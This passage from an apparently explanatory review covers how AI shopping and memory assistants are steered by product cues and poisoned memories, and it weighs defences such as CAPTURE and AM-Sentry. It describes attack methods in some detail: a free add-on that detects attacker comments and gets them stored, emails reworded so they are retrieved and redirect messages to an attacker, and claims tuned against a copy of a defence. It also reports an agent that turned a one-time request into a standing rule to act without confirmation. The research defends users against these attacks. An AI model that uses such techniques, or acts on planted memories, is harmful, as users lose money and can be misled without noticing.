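The agent must then weigh the products it has found. Li and colleagues asked Sol for a laptop with two qualities, such as low weight and long battery life, and changed only which one they mentioned first. Of the products it inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named quality in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. It explained that the user wanted to prioritise that quality, although the request gave no priority. A remembered preference also reaches the model as text near the request, so the model might give it more weight than Ruth would, but the researchers did not test this.

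Other experiments vary the shop page. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran over 80,000 trials on 17 models with software called ABxLab. In each trial, an agent saw two product pages and put one product in the cart. The researchers varied prices, ratings and the order of the pages, or added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" Some of these differences shifted an agent's choice by more than 90 percentage points. In a comparison group of 30 people, the effects were 4 points for order, 5 for ratings, 9.4 for price and 9.9 for added lines. The researchers treat the agents' stronger reactions as bias. That is fair for order, but an agent that nearly always takes the cheaper of two similar products is doing what most shoppers would want.

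Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed eight products at a time to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and assigned labels at random. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, a "Sponsored" label lowered that chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, while "Overall Pick", the shop's own endorsement, raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%. These are the effects when the product's position stays the same. In a real shop, the sponsored product also gets a better position, which may outweigh the penalty, as in the marketplaces of Li and colleagues. A planted preference avoids the penalty because it carries no label and looks like Ruth's own wish.

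Allouah and colleagues also told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price. The agents then reacted more strongly to price and less to "Overall Pick", though position still affected their choices. A single sentence about what the user wants, such as a saved preference, can therefore reorder a shortlist.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more a seller could charge, which the percentages above do not show. They took pairs of nearly identical products, added a sentence to the description of one, and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, with six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The table shows four results for headphones on GPT-4o, their main test model.

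| Sentence added to one product | Chosen at equal price | Extra price at which the agent chose it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best seller with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral fact about the serial number | About 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the other product: 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

The stock notice almost always decided the choice when prices were equal, but a small price difference cancelled its effect. The sentence about buyers who keep the product decided fewer choices, but it took a much larger price difference to cancel its effect. The effects also varied greatly between models. A recommendation by audio experts was worth 19.8% of the price on GPT-4o and 1.6% on Claude Sonnet. The percentages are rough because each category had only six pairs and rewording the task shifted the results by up to about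 8 points.

Cues can also be visual. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) made a nearly invisible change to a product's picture and raised the product's selection rate from about 20% to 83.7%. They needed access to the model's internals to do this.

Many of the models in these studies are old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. At low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 hardly ever bought the best product on Li and colleagues' general shopping site when the sales techniques were on, while Sol bought it in 51.7% of runs.

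Ruth may see brand X at the top of a list, but not the score that put it there.

### What a false preference is worth in money

A simple choice model shows how a remembered preference trades off against price. Suppose two oat drinks, X and Y, suit Ruth equally well. The assistant gives each a utility, a score for how good a choice it is:

*U*(X) = *q* − *a* × *p*(X) + *b*

*U*(Y) = *q* − *a* × *p*(Y)

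Here *q* is the quality the two drinks share, *p* is the price, *a* is the amount by which each extra euro lowers the score, and *b* is what the false preference adds to X. If *g* is the price of X minus the price of Y, the probability of choosing X is

*P*(X) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* − *a* × *g*))

The assistant is equally likely to choose either drink when *b* = *a* × *g*, so a price gap of *b*/*a* cancels the bias.

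For illustration, let *a* be 2 per euro and *b* be 1. At equal prices, the assistant chooses X 73% of the time instead of 50%. X would have to cost 50 cents more than Y to cancel the bias. If X costs 40 cents more, the assistant still chooses it 55% of the time, against 31% without the false preference. At that price gap, over a year of weekly orders, Ruth gets about 12 more cartons of brand X and pays about €5 extra. She would hardly notice this, but a company that had planted the same line in thousands of profiles would notice the extra sales.

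Allouah and colleagues' estimates allow the same calculation with measured values. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.060 to a product's utility, and the coefficient for the logarithm of price was −1.623. Dividing 1.060 by 1.623 gives 0.653, the increase in log price that would offset the label. Since *e*^0.653 is about 1.92, a seller with the label could charge 92% more without losing sales to the other products. The figure was 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

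A large *b*/*a* can come from a strong preference or from an agent that is not very sensitive to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some of Buecheler and colleagues' promoted products at more than double the price. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%, so the added sentence was only part of the reason. A true saved preference for low prices would make *a* larger and so limit how much extra a false brand preference can make the user pay.

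The model also assumes that *a* stays the same when *b* is added. But on GPT-4o, the fitted effect of price was only about a quarter as strong with the best-seller sentence on one product as it was without any added sentence. If a planted memory works the same way, a calculation that uses the agent's normal price sensitivity will underestimate the bias.

### A brand planted on one site and recommended later

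Nobody has measured *b* for a planted memory, but Seo and colleagues measured how often a planted memory changed a recommendation. Their agent, OpenClaw, summarised popular social media posts every day. Under these posts, the attacker wrote comments that praised a brand as an ordinary opinion and contained no instructions. The attacker also offered a free add-on for making the summaries. The add-on detected the attacker's comments by a hidden pattern in their word choice and had the agent store them with a note about the decisions they were relevant to.

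The user later asked the agent about two competing brands. The researchers used 50 such pairs, from technology, food and drink, cars and cryptocurrency. Depending on the model, the agent favoured the planted brand in 97–100% of its answers, compared with 11–47% when its memory was clean. On GPT-5.5, the most advanced of the seven models, the rate rose from 39% to 98%. The researchers had first made sure that the comments were in memory, so these rates measure the use step.

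The attack depended on the add-on. In a test on DeepSeek V4 Flash without the add-on's selection rule and special note, the agent favoured the planted brand in 22% of answers, no more than the 27% it reached with a clean memory, because the flattering comments had little effect among the many ordinary ones. With the selection rule alone the rate was 83%, and with both it was 100%. So a company that only posts a few flattering comments would probably achieve little. Getting people to install the add-on may be easier than it sounds, because it names no brand and contains no harmful code. Eight security scanners and the automatic check of OpenClaw's add-on store all passed it.

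A rate near 100% also doesn't show how strong the effect is. As with the stock notice on GPT-4o, a small price difference might reverse the recommendation, but Seo and colleagues didn't vary prices.

The researchers did find that a model's own knowledge can protect it from a planted claim. When the stored comments supported a well-known conspiracy theory, GPT-5.5 went along with them in only 28% of answers. When the researchers replaced the recognisable names with invented ones, the rate rose to 63%. A model has no such knowledge of Ruth's taste in oat drinks to protect it from a false line about them.

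The heartbeat experiments in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* required no add-on, but the user had to ask the agent to save something. False claims about financial products were more effective than the average across all subjects. When one of 20 posts was planted and the user made the most thorough request to save, these claims affected a later session in 33.3% of runs.

Ruth's genuine history may offer some protection. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that planted material reached later tasks less often in all five memory systems when they also held a long record of harmless conversations, because it had to compete for retrieval. In one system, it no longer reached later tasks at all. Saved photos could also carry a planted preference. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) describes pictures with hidden triggers that enter a recommender's long-term memory and later steer its plans towards, for example, high-margin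 products.

### The explanation, and whether people notice

If the assistant tells Ruth that it chose brand X because she prefers it, she can object. It might instead say that brand X is creamy and suits coffee. That may well be true, but it doesn't tell her that the assistant chose the brand because of a saved preference.

Experiments on sponsored recommendations suggest that people seldom notice being steered. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five language models. Afterwards, everyone said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted. Those who noticed nothing scored zero for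 detection.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

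The warning and labels roughly doubled the share of people who noticed the steering but hardly changed what people chose, and the 5.7-point difference in choices could be due to chance. Noticing the steering is therefore not enough to resist it. Without labels, only 22.3% of the people a model tried to persuade noticed any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

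Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues stress that people who had been persuaded kept their books about as often as the others, and that most of those who kept them still did so after learning about the promotion. But more than 60% of each group took the dollar. The choice mattered little to most participants, and people might resist more when buying something expensive.

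An assistant with a planted preference has no instruction to persuade anyone, so its influence on Ruth might be closer to the second row of the table, where sponsored books had only a small advantage over the 20% expected by chance. Ruth can also recognise a false statement about herself, an advantage the participants lacked. Neither difference protects her if the agent buys the drink without asking.

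A provider can label a promotion only if it knows about it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the major assistants that showed advertisements labelled them and mostly kept them apart from the answer. OpenAI, for instance, states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. That promise applies to advertisers who pay OpenAI, not to a company that plants a line in Ruth's memory through a "Summarize with AI" button or a document.

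### Confirmation, spending limits and signed mandates

Some assistants now complete purchases themselves. Qiu and Mei list Perplexity's Instant Buy and Microsoft's Copilot Checkout among the services available by May 2026. The last safeguard before the purchase is usually a confirmation screen with the product, the price and the delivery address. Ruth could notice an unfamiliar brand there, but the screen doesn't show her the alternatives, and the oat drink may be one line among thirty in a Friday order. A more useful screen would also show that a saved preference decided the choice, along with the price of the nearest alternative.

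A spending limit prevents large losses, but a purchase based on a planted preference can fall well below it. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), persuasive text on search and product pages led an agent to buy an item for $49.99, although it had seen one for $13.71. A limit of $60 would have allowed the purchase. Almost any limit would allow the 40 cents in the oat drink example.

Agents can also check their own decisions. Li and colleagues had agents write down the user's goal before browsing and verify the choice before buying. In the shop with 88 pages of results, this raised how often Sol bought the best product from 0% to 80.0%, while a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 4.2% on the easier tasks. The method helps keep the shop from steering the agent away from the user's goal. But if that goal includes brand X because of a false memory, the method might make the agent follow the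 false preference more strictly.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, instead addresses how a shop or bank can tell that a user authorised what her agent bought. It relies on mandates, which are digital records with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. As Google first described it, a user who is present at the purchase signs a cart mandate covering the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved.

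A signed cart would help Ruth if someone changed the order after she approved it, or if the shop charged her for something else. Whether she could get her money back for an oat drink she did approve is a legal question. Her signature shows that she approved the basket, but not that the shortlist was fair, because the cart mandate doesn't cover which products the assistant left out or why.

An intent mandate can contain the false preference. If the assistant drafts the conditions from Ruth's profile, it may write "brand X oat drink, at most €3", and she may sign it without much thought. When the agent later buys brand X for €2.90, the purchase matches her signed instructions.

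## Telling a change of mind from a planted claim: the CAPTURE experiment

If Ruth really has switched to brand X, the order she signed is right, so her assistant can't refuse every statement that contradicts her profile. If the profile lists brand Y and the assistant reads "I'll have brand X", Ruth may have changed her mind. She may also want a single carton for a guest, or she may be joking because brand X curdled in her coffee last week. The words may also come from a recipe page written by the maker of brand X.

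An assistant that accepts every such statement is easy to mislead, but one that rejects them all stops learning. *CAPTURE*, a September 2026 preprint by Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, describes a memory system designed to tell a change of mind from a planted claim. It also proves a limit on how well any system can do this using only a statement's timing and source.

### Mistakes in both directions

A planted claim can be worded like any ordinary fact. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested his own open-source memory system, Aegis, with plain false statements, such as that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when she had 20. The system's screening caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it blocked none of the 360 false statements. To reject the one about playlists, it would have needed the correct number already. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the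 memory, yet the share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A confident tone can even help an attacker, because systems that judge a claim's reliability from its text tend to accept confident claims, according to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026).

An assistant can also learn something false without an attacker. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, ran simulated everyday conversations with OpenClaw and found that it sometimes turned a one-time request into a permanent rule that affects safety, such as acting without confirmation. On GPT-5.4, ordinary conversations did about as much harm to the agent's memory as conversations with an injected instruction. A second model that checked for risky changes and reversed them removed almost all of this harm, but it also reversed many harmless changes.

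The opposite mistake is to hold on to an old preference. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences changed after events in their lives. One restaurant owner liked advice as stories, but wanted step-by-step plans once she was running for city council. She mentioned the campaign without saying that her taste in advice had changed. The researchers then asked 25 language models to pick which of five replies suited the user's current preferences. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing.

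When the models chose wrongly after a preference changed, they picked the outdated preference more than a third of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors had been random. But they did only 2.7 percentage points worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so change accounts for little of their poor performance. The test was also hard by design, since it kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the full history.

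### A limit on judging by timing and source

Two simple clues are available when a claim contradicts a stored preference. One is timing, meaning how long ago something last confirmed the stored preference. The other is the source, such as the user's own message or a web page. Hossain and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only these two clues must satisfy

*F* + *R* ≥ 1 − δ

where *F* is the share of planted claims that the rule accepts and *R* is the share of real changes that it rejects. The number δ measures how far planted claims and real changes differ in timing and source. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap.

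To see how δ works, take an invented example that ignores timing:

| Source | Share of real changes | Share of planted claims |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own message | 80% | 50% |
| A web page or document | 20% | 50% |

The two groups differ by 0.3 in each row. Half the sum of these differences is δ = 0.3. If the assistant accepts everything in the user's messages and rejects the rest, it accepts 50% of planted claims and rejects 20% of real changes. These two error rates add up to 70%, the lowest total possible.

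To prove this, let *G* be the share of real changes that the rule accepts, so that *R* = 1 − *G*. Then *F* + *R* = 1 − (*G* − *F*). A rule can make *G* larger than *F* only by favouring combinations of timing and source that are more common among real changes, and *G* − *F* can be at most δ.

Now suppose the provider wants the assistant to reject no more than 10% of real changes. With δ = 0.3,

*F* ≥ 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6

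so at least 60% of planted claims get through. In the example above, the result would be worse. To reject only 10% of real changes, the assistant would have to accept half the claims from web pages and documents, and it would then accept 75% of the planted ones.

This limit is for the worst case, where δ is the smallest difference an attacker can achieve by choosing when his claim appears and which web page, file or tool carries it. He may know how the defence works, but he can't log in as the user or see her private memory. Against a less skilled attacker, a rule may make fewer errors than this limit. The true worst-case error can also be higher than 1 − δ, because the best rule depends on the attacker, and the assistant has to choose a rule without knowing which attacker it faces.

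For the attacks in their own tests, the researchers compared 480 planted claims with 480 real changes on similar topics and estimated the difference between the two groups at 0.335, which makes the lowest possible total error about 66.5%. A source filter, which accepts preferences only from the user's messages, let through 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the real changes. These errors also add up to about 66.5%, so the filter did about as well as a rule of this kind could on these cases, even though it rejected nearly half of the real changes.

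Using more information can get around this limit. The user's history may show that she has switched between two brands before, or has mentioned the new one several times since. A separate classifier that used the whole history distinguished real changes from planted claims with 83.5% accuracy. Its two error rates therefore add up to 33%, half the total for the source filter.

### From a sentence to a stored preference

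CAPTURE first uses a small language model to extract any preference from each message, document or tool result and record its source, how widely it applies and whether it sounds permanent. About seven in ten inputs contain no preference, so the model must also learn to record nothing. In tests, it found 84% of the preferences and was right 79% of the time about how long they were meant to last.

A second component, the gate, compares the claim with what CAPTURE has learned about the user so far. It then chooses one of six actions:

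- keep the stored preference and ignore the claim
- add a new preference
- narrow the stored preference, for example to weekdays
- replace the stored preference
- quarantine the claim until something confirms it
- ask the user

If Ruth wants brand X only when her sister visits, the assistant should narrow her preference for brand Y, not replace it. An assistant that can only keep or overwrite a memory entry would get this wrong.

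The gate gives each of the six actions a probability and measures its uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 when one action is certain and about 1.79 when all six are equally likely. CAPTURE asks the user when entropy exceeds 1.24, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among three or four actions. The researchers chose this threshold to allow at most one question in every twelve interactions.

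CAPTURE puts each preference it accepts into one of three layers. The stable layer holds lasting facts and values, such as Ruth's vegetarian diet. The contextual layer holds preferences tied to a particular setting, and the transient layer holds passing wishes. To make confidence in a preference fade over time, CAPTURE multiplies it by *e*^(−γ*t*), where *t* is the number of days since something last confirmed the preference and γ is the daily decay rate. Each layer has its own rate, as do quarantined claims.

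| Where the claim is | Daily rate γ | Left after 1 day | Left after 7 days | Left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable layer | 0.01 | 99% | 93% | 87% |
| Contextual layer | 0.1 | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Transient layer | 0.5 | 61% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| Quarantine | 0.135 | 87% | 39% | 15% |

For quarantine, the value after 14 days is *e*^(−0.135 × 14) = *e*^(−1.89) ≈ 0.15. CAPTURE removes a quarantined claim when this value falls to 15%, so supporting evidence has about two weeks to arrive. The claim can't affect any reply while it is in quarantine. If the evidence arrives in time, the claim moves to the layer that suits it.

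Quarantine is suited to stopping an attacker who gets one chance to plant a sentence. It accounted for 58% of the planted claims that CAPTURE stopped. But it could lose a real change. If Ruth's new choice of oat drink is quarantined and she doesn't mention it again for two weeks, CAPTURE discards it.

CAPTURE replaces a preference in the stable layer only after at least two confident statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in the same session. This makes it hard for a single web page to change the assistant's record of Ruth's diet, but she would also have to repeat herself if she really started eating fish.

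After writing a reply, CAPTURE tests the memories it cites as reasons. It removes each one in turn, regenerates the reply, and drops the memory from the explanation if the reply stays the same. This could help with the shopping problem described earlier, where an assistant praises brand X as creamy without mentioning the saved preference behind the choice.

### The test on 480 episodes

To train and test CAPTURE, Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark called D-PREFGUARD. It has 2,400 episodes of 12 to 20 turns each. They kept 480 of these episodes, from 96 simulated users, for the final test. Some episodes contain no change. Others contain real changes, which may be sudden, gradual, recurring or limited to one setting. A third group contains sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints, and a fourth contains planted claims. In a fifth group, what the user wants conflicts with a safety rule.

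The table compares CAPTURE with four other systems. "Newest first" favours recent information. StateMem replaces an old preference whenever a new claim contradicts it, but keeps a record of earlier versions. The trained comparison model learned from the same labelled examples as CAPTURE and can also quarantine claims and ask questions, but it has no separate memory layers.

| System | Planted claims that changed a reply | Real changes followed | Sarcasm, errors and weak hints accepted | Replies preferred to those without personalisation |
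|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| StateMem | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% | 66.1% |
| Source filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 61.5% |
| Trained comparison model | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 69.3% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 71.5% |

The first column measures the full attack through the write, retrieve and use steps. CAPTURE's rate was higher for the write step alone than for the full attack. At that step, 18.8% of planted claims became available for later replies, compared with 27.5% under the source filter.

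CAPTURE did better than the source filter in every column. "Newest first" followed slightly more real changes, but also about half of the planted claims.

The source filter accepted 20.0% of planted claims here and failed to follow 25.9% of real changes. The total of 45.9% can't be compared with the minimum of 66.5%, because the planted claims and real changes in this test come from different kinds of episode, while the limit applies to the matched cases, which were harder to tell apart.

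Most of CAPTURE's advantage seems to come from training on labelled examples, not from its more unusual parts. The success rate of planted claims is 23.3 points lower with CAPTURE than with StateMem, and the trained comparison model already achieves 18.9 points of that reduction. Removing the equation that models how CAPTURE's picture of the user changes between messages also raised the success rate by only 2.1 points, compared with 22 points for removing the gate and 14 for removing source labels.

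Asking questions helped CAPTURE only modestly. Without them, its attack success rate rose by 5 percentage points, and the share of real changes it followed fell by 3.6 points. When the researchers let StateMem ask roughly as many questions as CAPTURE, its attack success rate fell only from 34.8% to 30.5%. StateMem was worse at choosing when to ask, so part of the benefit comes from recognising doubtful cases.

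### An attacker who knows the system

The 11.5% figure applies to attacks that were not written with CAPTURE in mind. In a harder test, the attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's trained model. The attacker generated 32 versions of each planted claim and used the copy to pick the one CAPTURE seemed most likely to accept without quarantining it or asking the user. This more than doubled the full-attack success rate, to 24.7%.

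The source filter's rate was 22.1% in the same test. The difference could be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that CAPTURE is safer than the filter against such an attacker. CAPTURE's remaining advantage is that it follows more real changes, 83.5% against 74.1%. For a provider whose main worry is a skilled attacker, the simpler, faster filter might be the better choice.

Keeping the trained model secret would make this attack harder, but perhaps not by much. The same method also succeeded 27.9% of the time against the trained comparison model, so an attacker might be able to practise on a similar system of his own.

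The researchers also recruited twelve people from outside the project to write 240 attacks. The recruits knew that the target was a personalised memory system, but not how CAPTURE worked or what the existing attacks looked like. Their attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% of the time against the source filter. The 18.3% figure is probably a better estimate than 11.5% of how often attacks that CAPTURE's designers hadn't anticipated would succeed against it.

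### Tests outside the authors' benchmark

Language models wrote the episodes in D-PREFGUARD, and the program that planned the episodes also supplied the labels CAPTURE learned from. CAPTURE may therefore have learned patterns specific to that program. The researchers reduced this risk by using different simulated users, topics and attack wordings, as well as a different language model, for the test episodes. They also had people label 720 events independently, and these labels matched the program's in 83.6% of cases.

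Running CAPTURE on outside data without retraining it is a stronger check. On HorizonBench, it scored 0.78 for revising its beliefs about the user, just below the 0.79 of "newest first". For resolving contradictions, it scored 0.72, against 0.65 for StateMem, 0.58 for "newest first" and 0.50 for the source filter. HorizonBench contains no planted claims, so these scores measure only how the methods handle real changes. CAPTURE also couldn't ask questions there, so it quarantined doubtful claims instead.

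The scores aren't comparable with the 52.8% that the best language model reached on the same benchmark. Even the system with no personalisation scored 0.42 for belief revision, while the 25 models in the original study were right only 26.3% of the time on average, so the two studies must measure different things. The high score for "newest first" is also surprising. Li and colleagues point out that their simulated users don't restate a preference after it changes, so a system looking up the most recently stated preference would find the outdated one.

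In the second outside test, forty real people talked to an ordinary assistant without personal memory in four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, they reviewed the preferences that the software had extracted and marked each one as genuine, temporary, limited to one setting or wrong. The researchers then replayed the conversations to each memory system and added six planted claims per person.

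CAPTURE followed 12% of these claims, StateMem 28% and the source filter 15%. The likely ranges for CAPTURE and the filter, 7–18% and 9–22%, overlap too much to establish which was safer. CAPTURE's replies also suited participants better than StateMem's, with average ratings of 4.1 and 3.8 out of 5.

Neither outside test shows how CAPTURE would handle real attacks on real users. The planted claims in the replay came from the researchers, and none of the participants used CAPTURE. The test periods were also short. In D-PREFGUARD, the typical gap between events was eight hours, so an episode probably covers days or weeks, while Ruth's profile has grown over years.

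An AI model, GPT-4.1, judged which replies were better in the main test. It agreed with the majority of human raters in 87.4% of cases, while human raters agreed with each other in 91.2%. Using an AI judge is a smaller concern than the origin of the episodes, but a two-point advantage over the trained comparison model could depend on the choice of judge.

### Text that the user pastes in

CAPTURE is weakest when the user pastes copied text into the chat. Ruth might paste part of a recipe page and ask for a vegetarian version. If the passage includes "I always use brand X", that sentence is labeled as hers because it arrived in her message.

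| How the planted claim arrives | Attack success: source filter | Attack success: CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|
| In a web page, document or tool result | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| In a summary containing planted text | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| In text that the user pastes | 43.6% | 17.5% |

The source filter is slightly better than CAPTURE against claims in outside material, but it does badly with pasted text because it treats the user's messages as trusted. CAPTURE can still detect that a pasted claim doesn't fit the user's history, but pasted text accounts for half of its failures. An attacker with a copy of the model succeeded in 38.1% of pasted-text cases.

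More reliable source labels would solve only part of this problem. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that a system should set an item's source when the item arrives and never infer it from the text. But that design also trusts input from a logged-in user, so it would presumably accept the pasted sentence unless the chat program marked it as pasted. The prefilled "Summarize with AI" links pose the same problem, although Hossain and colleagues did not test them.

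A patient attacker can also imitate gradual change. About a fifth of the successful attacks on CAPTURE repeated a small shift over many turns. Ruth's own taste might change the same way, and the researchers don't claim to have solved this case.

CAPTURE misses real changes mostly when the user only hints at them. If Ruth mentions that she has taken up fishing and cooks what she catches, a friend would conclude that she is no longer vegetarian, but CAPTURE may still treat her as vegetarian until she says otherwise.

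### The price of questions and delay

In the researchers' model, an assistant should ask the user a question only when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds κ + ε, where κ is the penalty for bothering the user and ε is the probability that the user's answer is wrong. They estimate κ at 0.094 and ε at 0.08, so the threshold is 0.174. An assistant with a 30% chance of guessing wrong should then ask, while one with a 10% chance should decide by itself. These figures are only illustrative because κ measures the loss from delaying an answer by one turn, which may not be on the same scale as the loss from a mistaken memory.

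CAPTURE asked the user a question in 7.8% of interactions. If Ruth made 30 requests a week, she would get two or three questions. About one in five of its questions was unnecessary, and it failed to ask in about 30% of the cases where it should have.

The preprint's introduction gives the added delay as roughly 630 milliseconds per turn, but the detailed results show that the full system adds 2,480 milliseconds. The smaller figure matches the delay from the gate alone. The source filter takes 480 milliseconds.

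Nearly half of CAPTURE's delay comes from testing which memories influenced a reply. Without that step, the delay falls to 1,450 milliseconds and the attack success rate rises by only 0.6 points, but the explanations become less accurate. A provider could run the step only before a purchase, when Ruth has the most reason to want an accurate explanation and may not mind waiting another second.

The experiments may also overstate how accurately users would answer CAPTURE's questions. In the main test, the answers came from stored text that was right 92% of the time. In the replay with real conversations, they came from the participants' own labels and always counted as correct. Nobody has measured how carefully a user like Ruth would read her twentieth question, especially if she just wants to finish her Friday order.

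## Rules for what may enter memory and what memory may do

CAPTURE checks how well each claim fits the user's history, so an attacker with a copy of CAPTURE can keep rewording a claim until it passes. A provider can also limit which sources may write to memory and which actions a memory may lead to. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested the GhostWriter attack and the AM-Sentry defence on the same agents.

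### GhostWriter's emails and invitations

GhostWriter targets an office assistant that reads incoming emails and calendar invitations and saves what it learns. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and when the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The attacker may be a stranger or a business partner who knows the user's colleagues and projects. To make the assistant more likely to retrieve the planted information, the attacker rewords the email until its meaning is close to the requests he expects, which he can estimate from a public collection of office emails.

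The researchers adapted five published memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) and ran each on four language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B). Each agent first processed a simulated work week of 32 emails and invitations. They then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each, with the planted text worded either as an order or as a polite statement.

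On average, the agents stored the planted content in about 98% of attempts, and it changed their behaviour in about 60%. The paper describes the 60% figure as the rate after retrieval, so if it excludes attempts in which the agent never retrieved the memory, the full attack succeeded less than 60% of the time. Retrieval averaged about 94% on the GPT and DeepSeek models, but some agents on Gemini and Llama retrieved the planted memory only 57% to 65% of the time.

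The 98% figure is a poor measure of how persuasive the emails were, because most of these systems save everything they receive. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite a message before saving it, ever failed to store the planted content.

### How AM-Sentry screens memories

AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness for the write step. At the most lenient level, a language model decides only whether the information will be useful later. At the middle level, a model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for usefulness (*u*), reliability (*r*), origin (*o*) and type (*t*). A program then calculates

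*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

*V* = *t* × (1 − *o*)

and stores the memory if its value *U* is above 0.4 and its risk *V* is below 0.6. The origin score is 1 for the user's own statement, 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact.

Even a preference from an unknown source has a risk of 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is below the limit, so the middle level can't reject any preference as too risky. It also can't reject a colleague's false address as too risky. It can still reject a claim as useless or unreliable, but if the model scores "Ruth prefers brand X" at 0.5 for both usefulness and reliability, *U* is 0.5 and AM-Sentry stores the claim.

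The strictest level uses seven scores. It immediately rejects any memory that scores below 0.6 for harmlessness. Otherwise it combines the other six scores, and a second model checks whether the text has manipulated the first. Suppose the line about brand X scores 0 for source and verifiability but 1 for the remaining four. Its combined score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, well above the required 0.4. Rejection would then depend on the harmlessness score, which is lowest for a memory that could change the agent's behaviour, as every preference does, including Ruth's real ones.

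AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the assistant retrieves them. It drops those that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain orders or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

The strictest level reduced the average share of polite planted statements stored to 15% on the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models. At the middle level, agents on Gemini still stored 70% to 84%. Llama handled the long checklist poorly and stored 77% even at the strictest level. With the retrieval screen added, attacks changed the agent's behaviour in less than 12% of cases on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama.

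Most agents lost little usefulness. On A-Mem, the score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1 with the screen or the strictest level. Llama lost more because it rejected many legitimate messages, and ExpeL also did worse as the rules became stricter. However, the researchers tested usefulness on their own simulated week, chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and did not test an attacker who knew about AM-Sentry. An attacker who knew about the defense more than doubled the success rate against CAPTURE, so the 12% figure is probably optimistic.

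### Why injection detectors miss planted facts

MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, has 3,240 attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes. The researchers trace these attacks to nine weaknesses in how agents write to memory:

- Two are in the language model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or remember which source a statement came from.
- Two are in the provider's instructions, which are often vague about what to save and don't tell the model to consider sources when it summarises.
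- Five are in the surrounding system. Nothing checks an entry before storage, and text from all sources is mixed together. An outsider can trigger a summary by supplying enough text. The agent saves new procedures without inspecting them, and later improvements build on any planted step.

The table shows the six classes of attack. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B. Each figure in the "followed" columns is the product of the study's two rates, which is valid because the researchers measured the later effect only for attacks that had already reached memory.

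| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct order to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| An order that waits for a reply such as "yes" | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
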